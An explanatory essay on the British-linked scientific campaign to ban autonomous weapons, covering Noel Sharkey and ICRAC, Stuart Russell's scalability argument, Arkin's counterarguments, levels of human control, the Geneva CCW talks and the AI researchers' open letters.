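# Noel Sharkey, Stuart Russell and the British scientific case for banning autonomous weapons

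## Who the critics are and what they want banned

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2007 a few scientists with British ties have argued that governments should outlaw such weapons by treaty, wholly or in part. The two best known are Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Sharkey has worked largely through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars that he and three colleagues founded in Sheffield in 2009. ICRAC is easily confused with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a far older and larger body that acts as guardian of the laws of war. The Red Cross also wants new rules, and in August 2026 it joined the United Nations in calling for bans and restrictions (Keaten, 2026,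 *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to perform the "critical functions" of choosing a target and attacking it. Taking off, navigating and landing without a pilot's help does not make an aircraft an autonomous weapon. A remotely piloted drone isn't one either, because a distant crew watches the video, decides what to hit and releases the missile.

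In June 2023, Sharkey gave a House of Lords committee the one-line definition of an autonomous weapon that he said the United States had started with: a system that, once activated, can select targets and kill them without further human supervision (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Most states now use some version of it, though the British government has used a narrower one. Richard Moyes, who runs the British campaign group Article 36, explained in the same session how such a weapon works. A commander activates it over an area, and its sensors search for anything that matches a stored "target profile", such as a particular radar signature. The match determines exactly where and when the weapon applies force.

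That description doesn't require artificial intelligence, and it covers weapons that navies and armies have used for years, such as Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that fires on incoming missiles. Neither Moyes nor Sharkey wants to ban missile defences, so the critics have had to separate the weapons they oppose from others that fit the definition. Sharkey distinguishes weapons that sense and react to incoming military objects from weapons to which someone has delegated the decision to kill. He gave the peers the example of MANTIS, a German system that shoots down mortar shells. He accepts that use, but he said the manufacturer's small print mentions that the system can also work out where a shell came from. If it then fired back automatically, nobody would have checked whether the mortar stood in the middle of a village, and Sharkey would count it as an autonomous weapon of the kind he opposes.

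Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, are close to that line. The Israeli Harpy, for example, homes in on air-defence radars when they are switched on. Sharkey calls this type a "cusp" weapon because the radar might be on a hospital roof.

People who want much the same law could classify the same attack differently, depending on how they define autonomy. In August 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians in Ukraine. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher and one of ICRAC's founders, doubted that it was fully autonomous. He explained in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that the drone's makers had designed it to recognise propane tanks and crash into them, and that a person had chosen that kind of target and pointed the drone towards a particular petrol station. But on Moyes's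 test the drone looks autonomous, since its sensors determined the exact point of impact.

Diplomats usually write "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), the campaign group Human Rights Watch recommended dropping the word "lethal", which many states had also requested.

### The law and the Geneva talks

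Critics and governments both argue from international humanitarian law, the body of rules that includes the Geneva Conventions and their 1977 Additional Protocols. They often cite two of its duties, distinction and proportionality. Distinction obliges an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality obliges an attacker to hold back, even from a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. Some civilian deaths may therefore be lawful, but the law offers no formula for how many, so someone has to weigh lives and homes against the value of a target such as a bridge.

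States also have a third duty, which applies before any fighting starts. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all uses. Moyes's organisation is named after this article. One of the main disputes between the campaigners and the British government is whether these reviews are enough for autonomous weapons or whether states need a new treaty.

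The campaigners propose a standard of meaningful human control, which broadly means that a person must understand and limit what a weapon will attack, where and for how long. Moyes told the Lords committee that a weapon would fail this standard if it went on learning new target profiles after launch, because its user could no longer know what might set it off. A weapon that nobody could confine to a set area and time would also fail. The phrase leaves a good deal open, since a person launching a radar-hunting munition would need to know much more to use it over a city than over an empty sea.

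Most of the diplomacy has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Campaigners often cite its fourth protocol, which prohibited blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread, as the ICRC (2026) notes in a paper urging early action. But CCW members decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in November 2026 they again failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the ICRC (2026) regretted.

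### Sharkey and the founding of ICRAC

Sharkey came to the subject from engineering. At Sheffield, where he was a professor from 1994, he used neural networks to study how a robot works out its own position and how a robotic arm's controller can adapt when someone moves or replaces its sensors. He also had a background in psychology and, as Scientific American noted, moonlighted as a judge on the BBC television contest *Robot Wars*, which gave him some public fame. He turned to the ethics of robots in 2005 and published his first warning about autonomous weapons in the *Guardian* in 2007. He told Times Higher Education (*Danger, danger*, 2009) that he sought press attention because armed forces had begun to use unmanned vehicles to kill as well as to watch.

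According to Scientific American, Sharkey's early proposal was a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons until they could comply with the rules of war. ICRAC later dropped that condition from its position.

In September 2009 Sharkey met three like-minded academics in Sheffield: Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher from Dortmund; Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology from New York; and Sparrow, from Monash University in Melbourne. The four founded ICRAC. Only Sharkey worked in Britain, and the "British" case against autonomous weapons has been international from the start.

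ICRAC's founders were worried about military robots in general, not only autonomous ones. Their *Mission Statement* asked governments only to begin a discussion about arms control for these robots, and listed what it should consider. The list included a prohibition on armed autonomous systems, and the founders stated that machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people. It also included the danger that robots might make it easier to start a war, limits on the range and weapons of remotely operated systems, and bans on nuclear-armed robots and on robot weapons in space.

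A year later, participants in an ICRAC experts' workshop in Berlin went further. They called for a regime that would prohibit the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robots, and proposed limits on the numbers, range, payload and endurance of remotely operated ones. They also demanded that at least one human being be personally responsible and legally accountable for any decision to use force. ICRAC dates their statement to October 2010, but September seems more likely, because a 25 September post on the blog Moral Machines, *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010), reported that the workshop had been held in the past week.

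The Berlin text passed by majority vote, with some participants disagreeing about the details or the underlying ethics and strategy. Twenty-one people signed it. The drafters anticipated the problem of existing defensive systems such as Phalanx, and allowed that a future convention might exempt automation that militaries had long used or that had a compelling case for protecting people from immediate threats.

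### From a call for talks to a call for a ban

ICRAC, a small scholarly group, had little lobbying power until it joined forces with organisations that had already won treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Representatives of seven groups formed a coalition in New York on 19 October 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. ICRAC sat on its nine-member steering committee with Human Rights Watch, Article 36, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences and others. The coalition demanded a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons.

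In May 2014, 87 countries attended the CCW's first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, where Sharkey and Asaro both spoke. In *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, Sharkey (2014) declared the first part of the founders' task complete, since governments were now discussing the issue. By his account, only five delegations (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) had called for a ban, while many others, including Britain, stressed meaningful human control over attacks.

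After its original request was met, ICRAC rewrote its mission. *ICRAC's new mission statement* (Sauer, 2014), published that July, demanded a legally binding treaty to prohibit the development, testing, production and use of autonomous weapons "in all circumstances". In 2009 ICRAC had presented a prohibition only as something for governments to consider. The members also widened the principle behind it to say that machines should not decide to kill "or use violent force", which would cover injury as well as death. The statement kept remotely operated systems, nuclear delivery and space weapons as subjects for further talks, but dropped the exceptions that the Berlin participants had contemplated. Read literally and with the usual definition of autonomous weapons, the 2014 wording would outlaw the ship-defence guns that Sharkey has since told Parliament are acceptable.

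The coalition meanwhile grew from 7 member organisations to 172, in 65 countries, in the years to 2020, according to the University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*. That document is an "impact case study", which a university writes to show its own influence, for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the exercise through which British funding bodies grade university research. The membership total comes from the campaign's website and there is little reason to doubt it. The starting figure is less reliable, because seven was the size of the founding group in 2012 and the steering committee alone had nine members by the London launch, which came before the period the submission covers.

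The university's explanation for the growth calls for more caution. It credits Sharkey's research with underpinning the campaign and, in large part, with the CCW's decision to take up the issue. This account relies heavily on confidential testimonials, including one from the campaign's leader. Human Rights Watch and veterans of the landmine campaign brought experience and contacts that a Sheffield laboratory could not have supplied. Money also helped the campaign grow. By the university's account, nearly all of its funding came from a group of anonymous private donors in Geneva, who gave $1.3 million in the 2019–20 financial year. Sharkey had helped to win donors over.

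The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, kept growing. In October 2025 it told the UN General Assembly that it had over 270 member organisations in more than 70 countries (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By then it was asking for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, a milder demand than the comprehensive ban it sought in 2013.

### What ICRAC asks for now

ICRAC itself has moved in the same direction. Its *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), which Asaro read to delegates on 13 May, follows the Red Cross in proposing two tiers. Under close regulation and human supervision, a weapon could autonomously target things that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations. Autonomous attacks on people would remain forbidden, as would those on civilian objects, even objects that an enemy was using for military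 purposes. This is a retreat from "in all circumstances", and it allows much more than defensive guns. Even a munition that hunts tanks with crews inside could be lawful.

ICRAC has also become more demanding about software that recommends targets to human commanders, which falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon as long as a person gives the order to attack. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (April 2025), the group worried that such software can generate targets faster than people can check them, which would make the human decision meaningless. It concluded that armed forces must not use AI in targeting at all where such use proves contrary to international law.

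Sharkey was still chairman of ICRAC when he appeared before the Lords committee in June 2023. ICRAC's web page now lists Asaro as chair, Sharkey as emeritus chair, and Altmann, Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London and Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University as vice-chairs. As of May 2026, the same page still carried the 2009 mission statement, which calls for discussions but does not mention the treaty the group has sought since 2014.

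ICRAC has also been quiet in public recently. In early August 2026, the newest items on its news page were its three statements to the UN from May 2025. The group may still have been active, since three of its officers serve as liaisons to Stop Killer Robots and may well have worked through that coalition. Sparrow also gave his interview on the Ukrainian case in September.

### Stuart Russell

Russell, who is British-born, joined the cause later, from the centre of AI research. He is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-wrote, with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, for decades the standard university textbook in the field. He has argued for a ban in open letters since 2015 and in one of his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC.

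Russell and Sharkey both want a treaty, but for different reasons. Sharkey first argued that machines lack necessary abilities, especially the ability to tell a civilian from a soldier. ICRAC has added that no machine should make the decision to kill, however well it performs. Russell mainly fears effective weapons that are small, cheap and so independent of human operators that a few people could launch them in enormous numbers. Better software would resolve part of Sharkey's original objection but increase the danger that worries Russell.

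## Sharkey and ICRAC: machines should not decide to kill

Sharkey and ICRAC raise two objections that are easy to confuse. The technical objection is that nobody can guarantee that a machine choosing its own targets will obey the laws of war. The moral objection is that handing a machine the decision to kill is wrong however accurate the machine is. Better engineering could in principle answer only the technical objection.

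### Learning from examples

Sharkey's early version of the technical claim was about programming. He explained in *Killing Made Easy* (2012) that a computer can carry out any procedure that can be written down in full, so the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" would work if anyone could define a civilian precisely enough. The law doesn't provide a definition that precise, since Additional Protocol I in effect defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant and the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense. Sharkey added that even a precise definition would not be enough, because a robot's cameras and heat sensors could detect a person but reveal little else about them.

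Machine learning has since made the written definition unnecessary. Engineers feed a program many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. When Sharkey appeared before the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee on 8 June 2023, he therefore criticised the examples, saying he did not know where examples of warfare would come from. Training can take millions of attempts, and no army could let a weapon make its early mistakes on real people. So engineers have to train the program away from the battlefield, and test it there too, on examples that were not used in training.

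Sharkey thinks such a test proves little about war. A chess program trained on many games will cope with new ones, but the new games are still chess. On a battlefield, he said, there may be no limit to what can happen, including tricks and spoofs by the enemy.

Sharkey gave the peers an example from Afghanistan. American marines had caught a group of insurgents in an alleyway and raised their guns to shoot. When they noticed that the insurgents were carrying a coffin, they lowered their guns, took off their helmets, bowed their heads and let the group pass. Sharkey said that an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them all. An engineer could train the weapon to spare people who carry coffins, but then, he said, "all insurgents would be carrying coffins". Soldiers can grow suspicious after seeing several funerals, but a weapon with a fixed exception would keep letting them pass, and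 the enemy could use each new exception as another disguise.

The story is better evidence about judgement than about law. The insurgents were arguably lawful targets despite the coffin, so a machine that shot them might have complied with the rules that Sharkey says machines can't be guaranteed to follow. Moyes explained the legal difficulty more clearly in the same session. He said that whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on the context and not on any visible feature, and that even carrying a gun does not automatically make someone a target. If that is right, nobody can reliably label the training pictures. Moyes also feared that the labels would introduce prejudice, leading software to treat people of a certain skin colour, age or sex as combatants.

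### Why testing would not settle it

Sharkey supports Article 36 reviews, but he told the committee that using one on an autonomous weapon is "almost impossible". Reviewers can measure the kinetic energy a new bomb produces, for instance. An autonomous weapon's effects depend on what it meets, and there is no formal method for testing that. Simulations don't show how the weapon will behave on a battlefield, least of all against another country's military systems. Sharkey added that only about 12 countries can carry out Article 36 reviews.

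A week after Sharkey appeared before the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, Russell described to it in more detail one way such weapons could fail. Researchers have repeatedly shown that they can alter a picture of a school bus, in ways no human would notice, so that a recognition program classifies it as an ostrich. By adding faint markings to solid objects, they have also made a program classify a plastic turtle as a rifle and a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. Russell said that an army that had obtained the enemy's recognition code could print a pattern on its tanks so that the enemy's weapons classified them as penguins. It could also print patterns on lampposts so that those weapons attacked them as tanks.

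Russell was less pessimistic than Sharkey about distinction, the duty to spare civilians. He thought it resembled what engineers already test AI systems for, though adversarial objects like the turtle posed a special difficulty. Proportionality worried him more. Whether an attack would cause excessive harm depends on the whole military situation, and he was unsure how anyone could design laboratory tests that represented the hard cases. His best suggestion was very large, realistic simulations in which people work full-time to put the system in difficult situations.

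Sharkey had split the same duty into an easy and a hard problem in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). The easy problem is to limit the damage once someone has decided to attack, by choosing a suitable munition and aiming it well. The American military already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". He wrote that if the target was near a school with 200 children, the software might reduce the number of children killed from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who also testified, said that a weapon cannot determine the strategic value of an attack, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*.

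### Arkin and the frightened soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accepts much of this but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He compares robots with how soldiers actually behave, and nobody can guarantee that soldiers will obey the law either. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin argued that robots might eventually do better. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain. It may also have better sensors, and it need not share the human habit of fitting new information to an existing belief, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If robots could outperform soldiers, he wrote, there might even be a moral duty to use them.

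Arkin made modest claims for the technology. He had tested his prototype only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". He would confine these weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of Korea's demilitarised zone. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

Sharkey's main reply was that Arkin had designed only the last stage of the machine. Sharkey pointed out that Arkin's "ethical governor" applied rules to information that other systems, not yet invented, would have to supply. On its own it could not tell a baby from a wounded soldier. Sharkey also objected to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin's design included a form of "guilt", which was a single number, V_guilt, that rose whenever the system registered an ethical violation (for which, Sharkey noted, it relied on human input).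 The rule was:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

Once the number passes a set threshold, the robot can no longer take any lethal action and stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat, which cuts off the heating at a set temperature without caring whether anyone is cold. He thought words such as "guilt" and "humane" would mislead lawmakers about what the software did, and he suggested "weapons disabler" as a more accurate name.

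This criticism of the language is mostly fair, but it doesn't refute Arkin's main argument, because a weapons disabler that deserves no moral credit could still save lives. Sharkey came close to conceding this in *Killing Made Easy*, where he wrote that the real value of Arkin's work would be to add safety constraints to armed robots. He also replied that a robot that can't feel a desire for revenge can't feel sympathy either, and that if soldiers behave badly, governments would do better to spend the money on training and monitoring them.

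Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major, made a more cautious version of the precision argument in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018). She noted that well-designed automation under effective human control could help armed forces comply with the law. She agreed with Sharkey that no machine can judge proportionality, but concluded that a ban is unnecessary because existing law already rules out unpredictable weapons. Her argument is compatible with nearly all of Sharkey's technical claim, but they differ over whether states will apply existing law strictly enough.

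### What the war in Ukraine adds

Part of Sharkey's early scepticism now looks mistaken. In 2012 he thought that robots might acquire some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. In 2023 Russell told the peers that object recognition had been solved in the early 2010s. Sharkey had acknowledged in a footnote that an unforeseen advance could change his mind.

Weapons that recognise kinds of object are now in use. In his September 2026 interview with Jacobin, Sparrow described an American anti-ship missile that crews fire in the general direction of an enemy fleet. It uses stored profiles to pick out the most valuable ship, and moves on to the next if another missile has already destroyed that one. Some Ukrainian drones will chase a tank or a person that an operator has designated, even after jamming has cut the radio link. Sparrow was struck that a Russian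 drone had reportedly killed three civilians at a petrol station and that it ran on a widely available Nvidia chip, but he did not think it had any remarkable new ability.

The petrol station case is weak evidence for the technical claim, because the drone apparently found the propane tanks it was built to find. The people who chose that target had already put civilians at risk, and more accurate recognition would not have helped the victims. Nor does the case show that software can tell a civilian from a fighter, since the drone did not have to make that distinction. It does show that a weapon can recognise its target correctly and still kill the wrong people. Taniel Yusef, a Cambridge researcher, had similarly warned the Lords that a weapon's mathematics could be accurate while the result on the ground was wrong. When a peer objected that humans make mistakes too, and that he had recently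 mistaken a dog for a cat, she replied that he had not shot it, Computer Weekly reported.

So the technical claim now looks too strong when the targets are ships, radars or tanks in places with few civilians. It remains plausible when the targets are people, especially where fighters wear no uniform, and for judgments of proportionality in any setting. Arkin's prediction is no better supported, because there is no comparison in any of these cases between a machine's record and that of soldiers facing the same choices.

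### Five levels of human control

Sharkey thinks that having a person approve each attack often fails as a safeguard against machines that can't be trusted alone. He adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machinery and set it out for diplomats in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), a short version of his chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016).

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
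|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

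Sharkey rejects level 3 as well as levels 4 and 5, which is stricter than many people would expect. He draws on psychological research showing that fast, automatic thinking suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle may look like an enemy to someone who hasn't noticed the wolf that is after his goats. People under pressure also tend to accept whatever a computer suggests, which is known as automation bias. Sharkey cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators working at level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. For level 4, he points to the American Patriot batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

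Moyes had reached a similar view with the political scientist Heather Roff. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote that pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without clear awareness, does not amount to human control. Under Sharkey's own conditions, the commander must know the target area fully at the time of the attack, notice any change since the planning, think actively about the target, have time to weigh the likely harm, and be able to call the attack off quickly.

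Taken literally, the scale would rule out weapons that Sharkey accepts. Phalanx works at level 5, and no sailor has time to meet the five conditions. In a paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) avoid this problem by keeping a slightly modified version of the scale but choosing the level by "if-then" rules, based on the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works. This explains Sharkey's own judgements better than his unconditional verdicts do, though states would have to agree on the rules.

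### The moral claim

Sharkey quotes Lee Fetterman, an American colonel who thought highly of the robot he had used to search caves in Afghanistan but said that "Men should decide to kill other men, not machines". One ICRAC member recalled, in the committee's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, that almost everyone found the thought of machines deciding to kill abhorrent, and that this repugnance could drive a global movement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also called the weapons "morally repugnant", as Hale reported in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (2026). But repugnance needs reasons to support it, because people have condemned other weapons before. Arkin points out that a pope banned the crossbow in 1139.

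Asaro argued in ICRAC's ethics statement of May 2025 that a person can justify killing someone only if they understand why force is needed and what may follow from it, and that accuracy is no substitute for that understanding. A proportionality judgement weighs things like a family's home, a military objective and a human life, which have no natural numerical values. A programmer who assigns numbers to them does so arbitrarily, and one who lets an algorithm learn the numbers from data has given up responsibility for them. He concluded that any life an algorithm decides to take is "by definition, taken arbitrarily".

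Asaro then distinguished between attacking a tank and attacking a person. The aim in war is to remove a threat, and the crew's deaths are a consequence of destroying the tank. The purpose of a machine built to hunt people is to kill them, and its designers have in effect "pre-authorized" the killing before anyone knows who the victims will be.

This part of the argument is vulnerable. A rifleman also aims directly at a person, and ICRAC doesn't object to riflemen as such, so directness can't be the problem. The objection must be that nobody judges the particular case. But an artillery crew shelling a trench doesn't judge each soldier in it either, and a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against that trench could have the same reasons for doing so. ICRAC could answer that the artillery commander at least knows what the shells will hit and when. That is a good reason to limit where and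 for how long a weapon may operate, but a weaker one for banning every weapon that targets people.

Sparrow has been franker than most campaigners about this difficulty. In *Robots and respect*, he argued that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but that it is still wrong. He bases this on the principle of distinction, which he thinks is justified by more than the number of lives it saves. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. He told *Jacobin* that it was hard to get too worried about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, but easier to see something "off" in an AI model such as Anthropic's Claude choosing targets.

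The campaigners also make an argument about accountability, which doesn't depend on dignity. Sharkey wrote that if a robot kills civilians by mistake, the fault might lie with the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who approved its use, and that punishing the robot would be meaningless. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman replied that trials are only one way of enforcing the laws of war, and that insisting on individual guilt could block machines that would reduce harm. Arkin holds that a human must always bear responsibility, as with any other weapon. A treaty could require this without banning the weapons, but investigators would still have to work out who was at fault.

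### How much to ban

In 2012 Sharkey called for "a total global ban" on developing autonomous lethal targeting, two years after ICRAC's Berlin workshop demanded a similar prohibition. In June 2023 he made a narrower request to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, asking that Britain acknowledge the need for a prohibition on "very dangerous autonomous weapons systems".

He didn't define "very dangerous", but his examples indicate what he meant. He accepts weapons that "sense and react to military objects", which he calls SARMO weapons, including Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, though he noted that such systems have sometimes gone wrong. He considers radar-hunting munitions borderline and would reject a MANTIS that fired back at mortars. He also described REDOWL, a device that locates snipers by sound and could turn and shoot. Ricochets confused it, he said, and it might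 have fired on a friendly soldier who was shooting at the sniper, so nobody deployed it. The weapons he accepts mostly fire at things in the air that are unlikely to be civilian, while those he rejects fire at places where somebody may be standing.

Moyes offered the committee a more exact scheme, which would prohibit weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control and any that target people automatically. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, under rules requiring their users to keep that control. He presented those rules as a way of applying existing law, but admitted that the ban on targeting people goes further and is a precaution. The ban would cover the sentry guns on the Korean border if anyone switched them to their autonomous mode. Lord Hamilton asked whether he would hold to that if North Korea had identical guns, and Moyes said he would. He compared the guns to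 anti-personnel landmines, which most states have banned although they also have military uses.

ICRAC's 2025 position is close to Moyes's, and it is in tension with what Sharkey once wrote. In 2006 John Canning, a US Navy engineer, had proposed that armed forces should "let machines target other machines" and leave it to humans to target people. In *Killing Made Easy* Sharkey dismissed this as a fantasy about what AI could do. He imagined a robot killing a little girl for pointing her ice cream at it, and an enemy putting weapons on a school roof to draw fire. ICRAC would now allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, which would exclude the attack on the girl and probably attacks on most weapons that a person carries. The school is a harder case, because a radar on its roof is still a military object, and only a person who knows what is underneath it can decide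 whether to attack.

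## Russell and the open letters: cheap weapons of mass destruction

Russell is worried about people who wouldn't care how well a machine can judge a target, so his main argument doesn't depend on that ability. On 15 June 2023 he told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the case against small autonomous weapons was a matter of common sense, not ethics, and that the public understands why nobody sells nuclear weapons in Tesco.

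### How autonomy lets one person attack a city

If every piloted drone needs its own pilot, an attack with 10,000 drones takes 10,000 trained people willing to take part. An autonomous weapon needs no operator after launch, so one person or a small group can launch as many as they can afford. Computer scientists call this scalability, meaning that with a thousand times the hardware, you can do a thousand times as much. Google handles billions of searches a day by buying computers, and Russell thinks killing could work the same way. He used the phrase "scalable death" in *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. He imagined a buyer ordering a couple of hundred thousand Turkish Kargu drones, each about the size of a football, instead of a handful.

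Small drones need no rare materials, so factories could mass-produce them and arms dealers could resell them. Russell told the peers that about 100 million AK-47 rifles are in non-government hands, and he expected autonomous weapons to spread on that scale. Unlike a hydrogen bomb, which kills everyone and leaves a radioactive wasteland, a swarm of these weapons could pick out people by ethnicity, gender or age and leave the city usable.

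The errors Sharkey expects from machine recognition offer little protection against mass killing. Russell said that a self-driving car needs "eight 9s" of reliability, or working correctly 99.999999% of the time, while a weapon typically needs one nine (90%) at most. Someone who wants to murder an ethnic group and doesn't mind killing other people by mistake can use software that no law-abiding army would accept.

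Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist in unconventional weapons who appeared on the podcast with Russell, also thinks that large swarms could count as weapons of mass destruction, partly because their users could not control the harm. Even a tiny error rate produces many errors among 10,000 drones, and if the drones share information, one drone's mistake can spread to the rest. Russell is more worried about murderers using swarms that work as intended.

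The argument covers only small weapons that target people. Russell told the peers that autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft raise other problems, such as accidental escalation, and that there are few civilians underwater.

### What a million weapons would cost

Russell imagined that such weapons could cost as little as a landmine, which he priced at about £6, so a million would cost £6 million. But a landmine has no motors, battery, camera or computer, and the computer alone would cost many times £6 today. At £400 each, a rough assumption for a simple attack drone, a million would cost £400 million and 10,000 would cost £4 million.

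These sums leave out most of what an attacker would have to do. Someone must store the weapons, charge them, fit the explosives and bring them within range of the victims. If unpacking and arming each one took a minute, a million would take one person about eight years of full-time work, so the attacker would need a large crew or automatic launchers. Many weapons would also fail, miss or be stopped by defences. If one in ten killed one person, a million weapons would kill 100,000 people and 10,000 weapons would kill 1,000.

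So the comparison with a hydrogen bomb is plausible for a state, or for a group that a state supplies, but much less so for a small group acting alone. A wealthy armed group might still raise £4 million, and an attack that killed 1,000 people would be among the deadliest terrorist attacks on record. Russell concentrates on preventing mass production because it could lower the price.

### The sole-ownership fallacy

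Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that the weapons keep soldiers out of danger. Russell replied that this is true only if the other side has none. He calls the unstated assumption the sole-ownership fallacy: people imagine the new weapons with their own forces, and perhaps their allies, and forget that enemies and terrorists will get them too. The assumption was roughly true of the American Predator drone for some time. In Ukraine both armies have drones, and Russell pointed out that even piloted ones had made trenches less safe by dropping grenades into them and directing artillery fire.

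Russell compared AI researchers with the biologists who wrote to President Lyndon Johnson about America's biological weapons programme. The biologists warned that a successful programme would produce cheap weapons of mass destruction that others could easily make and would probably use against the United States. The country already had the world's strongest conventional forces, so it had little to gain from a weapon that anyone could afford.

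The precedent is encouraging but imperfect. The United States gave up its biological weapons and most states later banned them by treaty, but the Soviet Union joined that treaty and secretly kept a large programme. Armies had also found little use for germs on the battlefield, whereas autonomy helps drone crews in Ukraine cope with the daily jamming of their radio links.

### The open letters

The first letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015), an American public broadcaster. He and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, presented it at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and that if any major power pressed ahead with developing them, an arms race would make them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control",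 which would leave room for defensive systems. They explicitly excluded cruise missiles and piloted drones.

Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that the letter launched with over 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 from other people. The British signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, head of the London AI company DeepMind. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) also lists Huw Price, a co-founder of that Cambridge research centre. Stop Killer Robots (2015) later counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them (about 15%) from researchers. By May 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) had 34,378 signatures. When AI researchers asked the British government to consider a ban, the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, replied in 2016 that it was too soon.

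In August 2017 Walsh helped to organise a second letter, from the founders of AI and robotics companies to the CCW. The CCW's new expert group was due to meet that month but had to cancel because a few states had not paid their contributions. The 116 founders came from 26 countries, according to Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a press release that presented the letter as a call for a ban. Fortune (2017) noticed that the letter was more cautious. In Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and urged governments to "find a way to protect us all", but did not use the word "ban". Hassabis signed again, with his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, as did Richard Greenhill and Rich Walker of the Shadow Robot Company.

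In July 2018, signatories of the third appeal, Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons, and called on governments to pass laws against them. They argued, like Sharkey, that nobody should delegate the decision to take a life to a machine, and they shared Russell's fear of a destabilising arms race. At the launch, Future of Life Institute (2018) counted over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories, including DeepMind, University College London, Hassabis and the MP Alex Sobel. By April 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures.

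It is hard to know how much work the pledge prevented. Russell told the peers in 2023 that the biggest practical problem for governments wanting autonomous weapons, especially the US government, was that the most talented AI researchers would not work on them. He attributed this partly to higher civilian salaries, and mentioned the common view that China does not face the same reluctance.

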